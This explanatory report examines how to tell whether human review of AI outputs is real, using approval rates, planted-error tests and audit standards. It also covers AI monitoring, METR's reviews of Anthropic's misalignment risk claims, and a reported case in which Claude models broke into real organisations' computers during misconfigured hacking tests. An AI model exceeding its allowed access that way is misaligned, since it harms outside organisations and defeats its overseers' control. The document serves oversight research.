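A very short review time is strong evidence that nobody read the file, because there is a limit to how fast people can read. A long time is only weak evidence that somebody did, and a long average is weaker still. Suppose a clinician at the hypothetical insurer decides 90 of 100 cases in ten seconds each and spends 14 minutes on each of the other ten. Although she skimmed most of the cases, her average is 93 seconds, almost the same as Dr Moreno's time on case 20618.

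She may have had good reasons, if she could tell at a glance which ten were doubtful. To find out, the insurer could compare her review times with the length of the files. Someone who reads the files should usually take longer over 200 pages than over five. If her times don't vary with length, she is either using search to find what she needs very quickly or not reading the files. Times that vary with length are harder to fake than a minimum time, though a page-scrolling script would produce them.

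#### A 98% approval rate

Suppose the insurer's clinicians uphold 5,880 of the AI's 6,000 recommended denials in a quarter and overturn 120. Their approval rate is 98%. This could come from careful clinicians who review a very accurate AI, or from careless ones who review a poor AI:

| | Careful clinicians, accurate AI | Careless clinicians, poor AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials the AI recommends | 120 (2%) | 1,200 (20%) |
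| Wrong denials the clinicians catch | 108 (90%) | 96 (8%) |
| Correct denials they overturn by mistake | 12 | 24 |
| Total overturned | 120 | 120 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong denials that go out to patients | 12 | 1,104 |

The number of patients who wrongly lose cover differs by a factor of 92, and the approval rate is identical. The log gives one number, but that number depends on three unknowns:

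overturn rate = (error rate × detection rate) + (1 − error rate) × false-objection rate

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and the false-objection rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. The overturn rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.002 in the first case and 0.20 × 0.08 + 0.80 × 0.005 in the second, which is about 0.02 in both. Even with six million log entries, the insurer would know the overturn rate very precisely but not know which case applied.

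A small amount of evidence from outside the log helps. The insurer could ask other clinicians to decide 60 of the upheld denials from scratch. They would probably find no wrong denials in the first case and about 11 in the second. Even if careful clinicians disagree on 10% of denials, there would be about 6 disagreements in the first case and 16 in the second, which is usually enough to distinguish the two cases. The insurer can measure the detection rate more directly by planting errors.

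Changes in the approval rate are more informative than its level. If the insurer installs a new model that makes half as many mistakes, attentive clinicians should overturn roughly half as many denials. If they keep overturning exactly 2%, they may be following a habit or an unofficial quota.

Clinicians can also easily meet a quota without reading anything. If they know that a 100% approval rate looks suspicious, they could overturn one denial in 50 at random. With the poor AI, about 24 of the 120 denials they overturned would be wrong and 96 would be correct, and the log would still show a healthy-looking approval rate of 98%.

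#### Override rate

When reviewers can only accept or reject, the override rate is 100% minus the approval rate. The two rates measure different things when reviewers can also ask for more information or refer a case to someone else. For example, a reviewer who refers every hard case to someone more senior may have a low approval rate without ever changing a result.

The override rate also depends on how much work each answer takes. Day and another former medical director told Rucker and Armstrong that denying a request was quicker than approving it, because the nurses supplied denial wording that a doctor could paste in. Staff called this "click and close". Cigna said that it was unaware of the term and that denials took longer because they required deeper review. Whichever account is right, an organisation should find out which answer takes fewer clicks before it interprets how often reviewers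 choose each one.

Managers can fairly compare reviewers' override rates only if the software assigns cases at random, because a clinician who gets the hardest files should overturn more denials. Even then, a careful reviewer can have a low override rate by chance. If 20 equally careful clinicians each review 300 cases and overturn six on average, there is nearly a 30% chance that at least one clinician will overturn no more than one case.

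#### Edits

Many AI systems draft text, such as clinical notes or replies to patients, for a person to correct. If the log keeps both the draft and the final version, software can count the characters that changed. This count is a poor measure of whether the reviewer caught anything important. Day replaced one name with another in the newborn's file, which probably prevented a wrongful denial. A clinician who rewrites the opening paragraph of an AI draft in a warmer tone changes far more text but may miss a wrong dose in the next paragraph.

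It would be better to count only substantive changes, such as those to names, doses, dates or the decision itself. But if the drafts are good, these should be rare, and a reviewer who makes none in a month could be careful or not paying attention. The same three unknowns apply here as with approvals.

The edit count is also the easiest of the five measures to inflate by accident, because a reviewer who often changes the AI's punctuation will look very diligent.

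#### Written reasons

An auditor can at least disagree with a written reason. The second denial that van Terheyden received, for example, was specific to his case but obviously circular. The log would have recorded that a doctor gave a reason, but someone would have had to read the reason to tell that it was bad.

Cigna says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* that the letters it sends after a PxDx denial include the specific reason and the relevant coverage policy. These details are useful to a patient who wants to appeal, but they aren't evidence that a doctor thought about the claim, because the software has already identified the policy the claim failed to meet and could fill in the reason by itself.

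Reviewers can give identical reasons without being careless. If 500 people claim for the same test without a qualifying diagnosis, the accurate reason for each decision is the same. An auditor might be more worried by 500 fluent, varied and detailed explanations from a clinician who decides a case every 94 seconds. A language model can now write a convincing reason from a file that nobody has opened, so written explanations are much weaker evidence of review than they were a few years ago.

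### Searching 481 million transcripts

AI companies log more of their models' activity than people could ever read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of its logs for a particular kind of accident. Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet.

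Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it found a set that the first search had missed. This set contained evidence of a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had been in the company's records for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude to review. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At Dr Moreno's pace of 94 seconds per transcript, people would have needed about 240,000 hours, or more than 130 working years, to review the 9.2 million, so Anthropic had little choice but to use an AI.

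The wider search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might be worse at recognising incidents that look different. The first stage looked only for internet access, so it would have discarded any misbehaviour that didn't involve the internet.

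Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it had to prepare a complete set for someone else. Preparing that set was arguably both the most useful step and the least technical one.

### METR's review of a safety statement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much closer to the claims director's quarterly statement. It argues that the danger of catastrophic harm from the company's models is low. It is far more detailed than the director's sentence, with numbered claims, a list of limitations and descriptions of the company's safeguards, which include automated monitoring and reviews of proposed code changes. It also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which can't count as independent evidence.

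*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also retroactively raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological weapons, because it had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content. The earlier weapons rating could therefore have been sincere even though it relied on a control that wasn't fully working.

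In October 2026, three outside researchers from METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

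So the outsiders accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. The rejection matters more for judging whether oversight works, because a low rating that depends on weak models will stop being valid as the models improve, whereas one that depends on good monitoring might last. The rating alone doesn't show which of these it depends on, and the 98% approval rate has a similar limitation.

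The researchers had also seen the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, with no way to tell.

This was still a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and did not examine the underlying records, so they compared a short statement with a longer one by the same company. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR says Anthropic's feedback changed none of its conclusions. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the plants usually reported what the plants wanted, and METR plainly didn't do that here. But outsiders would probably never learn of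 a review that a company had vetoed, so the published reviews may be more favorable than the full set.

METR had much more access for its next project, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw extensive internal data as well as the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

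The public and private versions also differed on how much AI had sped up research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with that estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

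METR's greater access did not mean more evidence for everyone else. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it could help other AI developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry. METR was allowed to say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent omission, but readers still have to take METR's word for what the hidden evidence shows. METR does have less to gain than Anthropic.

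Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of outside verification is premature because AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A claim that risk is "low" is hard to audit. The public would learn less about catastrophic risk from a narrower claim, such as the share of code changes that a person read before release or the number of days each filter was switched on, but an outsider with the logs could prove it wrong if it were false.

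## Testing reviewers with planted errors

An insurer can give its clinicians some denials it knows are wrong and measure what share they catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, and researchers now use the method on people who review AI outputs. It is the most direct evidence an organisation can get that its oversight is real. But the score only measures how well people catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant, and real errors can be harder to catch. In several recent experiments, reviewers missed more than half of an AI's known errors.

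### Planting a wrong denial

The insurer's best source of realistic errors is probably its own past mistakes. Staff could take a denial that the company reversed on appeal, change the names and dates, and put the case in a clinician's queue with the AI's original recommendation. Past appeals contain only mistakes that somebody noticed, so staff should also write cases with errors that are harder to spot.

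Omissions deserve particular attention because they may be especially hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all deletions of information. Human reviewers may well have the same difficulty. In the insurer's case, an AI summary could omit the patient's failed outpatient treatment.

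Somebody then has to confirm that each planted error is an error. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, altered 34 of an AI's scores for teaching videos but discarded eight because expert opinion was unclear or a rater would have needed knowledge from outside the video. The insurer could use a planted denial only if three clinicians independently agreed that the company should have paid.

A planted case has to look like any other on Dr Moreno's screen. Internal audit should choose the planted cases and keep the list, because a claims director could choose easy ones. If the auditors send the regulator a hash of the list before the quarter begins, nobody can later drop the cases that clinicians missed.

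Airports typically plant images in 1% to 4% of bags. At 1%, the insurer would add 60 wrong denials to the quarter's 6,000 real denials. If Dr Moreno upholds a planted denial, the software must record the miss and stop the letter. A second barrier, such as a case number that the mailing contractor's system rejects, is sensible in case the first fails. The auditors also have to remove planted cases from the insurer's other counts, or the planted denials that clinicians upheld will look like missing letters.

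The auditors should count an error as caught only if the reviewer changed the result. Dong and colleagues' raters often said they disagreed with a planted score, but they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing one. The auditors should also count false alarms, because a clinician who overturns every denial will catch every planted error. For this they need denials they know are correct, which they can find by having other clinicians decide a random sample of real denials.

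### What 60 planted errors can show

Suppose the clinicians catch 45 of the 60 planted errors. Their estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. If they caught 450 of 600, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would be about 71% to 78%. Planting ten times as many errors therefore makes the interval about a third as wide.

If the clinicians catch all 60 planted errors, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. Clinicians who miss 5% of errors have a 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6% chance of catching all 60.

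To turn the detection rate into a number of patients, the insurer also needs to know how often the AI is wrong. If 3% of 10,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers miss a quarter of those, then

10,000 × 0.03 × 0.25 = 75

wrong outputs get through. The interval for the detection rate alone makes this anything from about 47 to 112. The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If reviewers catch 75% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, 120 get through.

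The insurer can estimate the AI's error rate by combining the test with its audit trail. The trail supplies the overturn rate, and the test supplies the detection rate and the false-objection rate. Then

error rate = (overturn rate − false-objection rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-objection rate)

The test easily distinguishes the careful clinicians from the careless ones, even though both had a 98% approval rate. Of 60 planted errors, the careful clinicians should catch about 54 and the careless ones about five. The careless clinicians catch 8% of errors and wrongly overturn 0.5% of correct denials, so the formula gives an AI error rate of (0.02 − 0.005) ÷ (0.08 − 0.005) = 20%. This estimate is very sensitive to small mistakes in measuring the false-objection rate. If the auditors had measured that rate as 1% instead of 0.5%, their estimate of the AI's error rate would have been about 14%.

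### Baggage screening

Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which is older than airport screening, to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In the airport version, *threat image projection*, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat. The software immediately shows her whether it had inserted a threat image. If it had, she examines the bag again with that image removed.

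Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The airport aimed to plant an image in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew it was testing them.

The researchers wanted to know how many images an airport needs before it can compare one screener with another. They measured this with *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. Reliability rises with the length of the test according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

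r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. A reliability of 0.8 took 159 images, and 0.9 took 357.

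The insurer can't come close to these numbers for one clinician. If Dr Moreno decides 300 cases a quarter and the insurer plants 1% more, she will see three planted errors a quarter and need more than eight years to reach 100. The insurer can use the test to assess its department, but it would be unfair to discipline her on the result.

Planted images are of little use unless they predict how screeners handle real threats. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding the real item rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on planted images. This is good evidence that the planted test measures the ability to find real items, though it comes from one airport. Buser and colleagues cite earlier work by Mitroff and colleagues that found a moderate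 correlation in one dataset and none in another.

Screeners also scored higher on planted images than on covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images will probably catch a smaller share of real threats. One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues describe, screeners judged about a third of one airport's planted images to be unrealistic.

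Scores rose over the four years, and by the end the airport needed 189 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, because so many screeners scored close to the maximum. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have started to recognise the images, and Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. The average screener saw 345 images every half-year, or about 2,760 over the whole period. These came from two libraries of about 1,000 images each, and the airport replaced at least 10% a year, so screeners must have seen many of them more than once. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easy images when the average score approaches 90%. An unusual patient is easier to remember than an image of a knife, so the insurer should probably retire a planted case once a clinician has seen it.

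### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in an artificial baggage task rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, answer "nothing there" sooner and become less willing to report a target.

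The problem is hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven experiments in which slowing people down did not help, and neither did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets can help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the real displays contained one. When the researchers mixed in extra displays with known targets and gave feedback after each, students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students and two kinds of target, the detection rate for real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

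But in another experiment, where the students searched for both a T and an O, planting only Ts made them no better at finding the O. Likewise, an insurer that plants only wrong diagnoses might make its clinicians better at spotting those but no better at noticing missing test results. Their detection rate would then rise faster for planted errors than for real ones.

Planting errors also changes the vigilance it is supposed to measure. This is partly a benefit, but the result applies only while the planting continues. If the insurer plants errors for one week each quarter, it will learn how clinicians perform only in that week. Planting errors at a low, steady rate all year avoids this problem. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, planted targets raised the overall share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Planting errors in 1% of cases when the AI is already wrong in 2% is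 a much smaller change, so the insurer should expect less distortion and less improvement. Reading a medical file also differs from searching for a letter, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

Reviewers could get worse at catching errors as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a new model reduces the number of wrong outputs per 10,000 from 300 to 50, but reviewers who used to miss a quarter of errors now miss half. The number of errors that get through still falls, from 75 to 25, but the insurer would expect only 12 or 13 if it relied on the old detection rate. It would need to repeat the test after each major change to the AI.

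### People reviewing AI outputs

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to complete six small tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had told them that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects with usable results, or 39%.

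In Dong and colleagues' experiment, 12 experts with teaching experience reviewed an AI's scores for videos, including the 26 valid planted errors. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong but did not mention planting. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. (Here a catch meant disagreeing with the score, whether or not the expert then changed anything.)

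Detection varied a great deal within both experiments:

| Reviewers | Condition | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | First round | 28% |
| Programmers | Second round, after seeing their first results | 51% |
| Programmers | Hardest task | 8% |
| Programmers | Easiest task | 75% |
| Programmers | Beginners | 17% |
| Programmers | Advanced | 57% |
| Video raters | AI score altered by 2 points | 29% |
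| Video raters | AI score altered by 4 points | 55% |

The improvement in the second round could come from the feedback or from practice. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so those two figures are rough. But results differed so much between tasks that the same people would have looked nearly useless or fairly competent depending on which defect the researchers used. An insurer therefore can't use a detection rate from someone else's experiment, and it can't compare its own scores from two quarters unless the planted errors were about equally hard to find.

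Asking the programmers how confident they were would not have revealed most of the missed defects, because they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of them. They spent longer on tasks in which they found the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but they may have spent some of that time fixing it.

Planted errors can also mislead doctors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, planted errors in three of six cases for 72 physicians. The researchers showed one group the AI's general accuracy and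 a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

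Persuasive presentation can make reviewers miss more errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice when it had no supporting citation and 35% when it had one. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the advice, and those who already believed the advice may have been more likely to say it did. The AI still raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, so people can benefit from an AI while being poor at catching its mistakes. Better displays don't reliably help people catch more of them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

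Results from settings closer to real work are mixed. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the human member of a team of AI agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors in three experiments. The agents caught many errors themselves, so some of the errors the human didn't detect were still caught. Lung pathologists did much better. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI showed them a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of the observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an error. Pathologists can check a prediction against the slide in front of them, which may be easier than checking code for a case nobody has tested.

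*A large language model for complex cardiology care* also reports, encouragingly, that cardiologists who oversaw an AI identified most of its hallucinations (statements it had made up). But the estimate that 6.5% of the AI's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations came from cardiologists' own reports, which can't include any that they all overlooked. Researchers who plant errors know the right answer before anyone reviews the case.

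### What to tell the reviewers

Dong and colleagues hid the planting from their raters, but an employer doesn't need to. The airport's screeners knew about the planted images and still missed some. The insurer could tell its clinicians that it plants errors all year and how it uses the results, and keep secret only which cases contain them. This removes most of the deception. It may also make the clinicians more careful, which is welcome as long as the planting continues.

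Clinicians who know about the test have a reason to look for planted cases, and they may warn each other. A patient with no earlier claims, or a file whose dates don't match, would reveal the test to someone who had not read the medical evidence. The insurer could check whether the planted cases are recognizable by asking a few clinicians to pick them out of a mixed pile without reading the medical details. If the clinicians do better than chance, the cases need to be more realistic.

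It is less clear how soon to tell a clinician that she missed a planted error. Immediate feedback lets her learn from the miss, and the programmers' scores suggest that it may help, though any added alertness may fade quickly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task in which the AI had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Buser and colleagues also mention a risk that screeners who meet threats only as planted images will assume a bag is safe once the software shows that nothing was planted. Similarly, if Dr Moreno questions a denial and the screen shows "not a test", she could wrongly take that as confirmation that the AI was right. The software should never show that message while a real case is open.

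Planting errors also takes time. If the insurer discarded candidate errors at the same rate as Dong and colleagues, it would need about 79 to get 60. If three clinicians each spent 20 minutes checking every candidate, and reviewing each planted error took another 20 minutes, the test would take about 100 hours a quarter. Properly reviewing the 6,000 real denials, at 20 minutes each, would take 2,000 hours. Spending an extra 5% to find out whether those reviews catch errors seems reasonable.

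Planted errors can also make reviewers resentful, and this harm is harder to measure. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and in the euro-coin experiment, students whom the employer monitored became less punctual. The insurer can reduce this risk by using the results to fix problems with the work before it blames anyone. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence and authority to exercise independent judgement, and planted errors can help test this. If clinicians catch 80% of errors when they have 20 minutes for a case but 30% when they have six, the insurer has learned that its quota is too high.

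## What auditors, regulators and courts accept as evidence

Auditors, regulators and judges had to decide how far to trust records of checks long before anyone used AI to recommend decisions. None of the rules below treats a log or a signature alone as proof that a review could have caught a wrong output, though a log can show that a step took place and a signature can establish who is responsible for it. American auditors have the most detailed method for judging whether a review could have caught an error. The EU's AI law separates logging from oversight most clearly, but it is not yet settled what evidence of oversight its enforcers will accept.

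### Testing a reviewer's sign-off

A listed company's accounts depend on many reviews like Dr Moreno's, in which a manager looks over figures that somebody else prepared, asks about anything odd and signs. Inspectors from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, found that some audit firms relied too heavily on these reviews without considering whether the reviews addressed the risk of error. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), the PCAOB's staff warned that an auditor who only confirms that somebody signed a review learns almost nothing about whether the review works.

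The alert is staff guidance about financial reviews, so nobody has to apply it to denied claims, but its method would need little change to work for them. In its example, a company has four branches, and each month every branch's controller compares the branch's expenses with last year's and with the forecast, investigates differences above a set threshold, and discusses them with the finance chief. To test this, the auditor picks some of these reviews, obtains the figures the controller used and repeats the comparison. If the auditor finds a large difference that the controller overlooked, the controller's signature doesn't show that the review was effective.

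The auditor also asks whether the review could work even if everyone performed it perfectly. A review of each branch's expenses is more precise than a review of the company's total, and a low threshold catches more than a high one. The same questions fit the insurer:

| What the auditor examines | In the alert's example | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | Last year's figures and the forecast | The medical file, or only the AI's summary |
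| Trigger for investigating | A threshold set by the finance chief | Whatever makes a clinician doubt a denial |
| Steps taken | How the controller looked into a difference | Which records Dr Moreno opened and whom she asked |
| Outcome | Whether somebody corrected the accounts | Whether she stopped wrong denials |
| Independent repeat | The auditor redoes the comparison | A second clinician decides the case afresh |

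Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, auditors can't conclude that a control works merely because they found no errors in the accounts. They must also judge the severity of a weakness by what could reasonably go wrong, whether or not anything has. If an insurer defended its reviews by pointing out that few patients win appeals, an auditor following this standard would rightly reject that defence, because most patients never appeal.

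The riskier a control is, the more evidence an auditor needs. AS 2201 lists complexity, the amount of judgement involved, a history of errors and changes in key staff as reasons for more evidence. It generally treats an automated control as lower risk if the company's wider controls over its computer systems work. So the auditor might accept fairly modest evidence that the insurer's software holds every letter until somebody presses Confirm. She would need much more evidence that the person pressing it makes good decisions about rehabilitation.

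Auditors also have to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them. This would make it harder for a department to pass by reading files carefully only in the last week of the quarter. Auditors shouldn't use the work of people who lack objectivity, however competent. If the insurer's second clinician reports to the claims director, an outside auditor would have reason to discount her results.

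### Why auditors still collect signatures

AS 2201 requires auditors to test a company's controls and to obtain a written statement in which managers acknowledge responsibility for the controls and confirm that they have evaluated them. The statement gives the auditor little reason to believe that the controls work, but it makes it hard for managers to deny responsibility for them later.

Staff's answers can be enough by themselves in one narrow situation. An auditor who tested a control in September may need to know whether it was still working at the end of December. Asking staff may be enough if the risk is low, the earlier tests found no problems, little time has passed and nothing important has changed. The 2013 alert criticises a team that went well beyond this by testing highly subjective controls three to six months before the year end, then updating the results only by asking general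 questions about whether anything had changed.

Clinical review of AI denials would almost certainly fail the low-risk condition, because it depends heavily on judgement and a new version of the model could change what reviewers need to catch. If the insurer replaced version 3.2 in November, a September test and a reassuring conversation would provide little evidence of whether the review was working in December.

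### Checking the log before using it

Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, the quality of evidence depends on its relevance as well as its reliability. Daily hashes and separate signing keys can make the insurer's log more reliable, but not more relevant to whether Dr Moreno would have noticed a missing test result.

Auditors aren't supposed to take a computer-generated report on trust, even for something the log can show, such as how many denials have a recorded review. The PCAOB's inspectors found audit firms that had never tested the query that extracted a report's data, or that had tested a company's main IT controls but then relied on customised queries those controls didn't cover.

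A query could easily hide the insurer's missing reviews. Suppose the director gets her figure from this calculation:

share reviewed = denials with a reviewer's name ÷ denials in the review system

All 6,000 entries in the review system have a name, which gives a result of 100%. But the mailing contractor sent 6,012 letters, and the twelve without an entry are left out of that calculation. Using the contractor's count as the denominator gives 99.8%. The arithmetic behind the 100% is correct, so an auditor would find the problem only by asking where the denominator came from.

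The auditor also has to check the contractor's count if she gets it from the insurer. For financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, a new paragraph of AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company received from an outside source and then gave to its auditor. According to the PCAOB (2025), the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received and handled it. She must then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should prevent changes. She would avoid much of this work by asking the contractor to send her the count directly.

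AS 1105 also limits what an auditor can conclude from suspicious cases. Suppose internal audit picks the insurer's 50 fastest reviews, has a second clinician decide them again and finds 20 wrong denials. That is a serious finding, but the auditor can't apply the 40% error rate to all denials, because the 50 weren't chosen at random. If all 50 turned out to be right, the auditor would still know little about denials that took clinicians longer.

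When two sources disagree, the auditor has to do enough further work to resolve the discrepancy. She couldn't accept the trail's figure of 6,000 just because the trail is more detailed, or the contractor's 6,012 just because it comes from outside. If the claims department refused to let her see the event log, she would have to withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

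COSO, a private initiative of five accounting and auditing organisations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to AI systems that produce text, images or code. The guidance isn't law. Its most useful idea is that companies should treat an AI's output as a claim that needs evidence rather than accept it as fact by default.

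COSO also draws a working distinction between relying on an AI and merely getting help from it. Suppose an AI matches entries in a company's accounts with the supporting documents. If a manager approves the matches using only the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI. It isn't relying on the AI if somebody repeats the matching for all or some of the entries and records the result. A company that relies on the AI should document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose samples, show how it resolved exceptions and keep enough evidence of all this. COSO allows proportionately less evidence when the company doesn't rely on the AI.

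COSO wrote this distinction for financial reporting, but it also applies to Dr Moreno's review. The insurer is relying on the AI if she reads only the AI's summary and presses Confirm, but not if she works through the medical file and reaches her own view, even though the log entry could be the same in both cases.

This gives insurers an incentive to say that their clinicians always form their own view, so that they can claim the lighter standard of evidence. But an insurer can't know whether that is true without evidence about how its clinicians review, and the lighter standard might excuse it from collecting that evidence. It would be safer to assume that clinicians rely on the AI until a test shows otherwise.

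In the guidance, "human review" can also mean anything from repeating all of the AI's work to checking a sample of exceptions chosen by risk. A company that checks only such a sample could truthfully say it has a human in the loop even though no person looks at most outputs.

For AI that produces judgements and forecasts, COSO's suggested measures include the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off. Cigna would have scored very well on this measure, because its doctors signed off on the denials that took an average of 1.2 seconds each. The PCAOB's staff had warned about this kind of evidence more than twelve years earlier. COSO does suggest other measures alongside it, such as the rate of made-up content in a sample. It also recommends periodically evaluating how effective the people who operate the controls are. Planting errors for them to catch would be a good way to do this.

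The examples of what to log mostly describe the AI system. For AI that affects important areas, COSO mentions prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, its parameters and any plugins. These records would help an investigator reconstruct why the AI recommended denying case 20618, but they wouldn't show whether Dr Moreno opened the physiotherapist's report.

### Logging and oversight in the EU AI Act

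The EU AI Act covers logging and oversight in separate articles. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use the systems to keep the logs. Article 14 requires that people can understand the system, intervene in its operation and override it. A company can therefore meet the logging duty and still fail the oversight duty, as Janssen also points out.

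*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns these duties into lists of specific failures that software can look for. The logging failures include missing events, logs kept by hand, and records with no link to the version of the AI. The oversight failures include reviewers who can't disregard, override or reverse an output in time, and reviewers who don't know enough about the system's limits. The insurer could have every one of these oversight failures even if its logging had none of the listed faults.

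The logging failures are also easier to check. In a test on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, software by Driouich and colleagues made no mistakes about whether a company's stated log retention period was long enough, because it only had to compare a number with the legal minimum. They think that whether people have an adequate interface for overseeing a system can only be judged once the system is running or under test. Their software reads questionnaires that companies complete about themselves and doesn't observe running systems, so it would pass a company that wrote "six months" but deleted its logs after six weeks.

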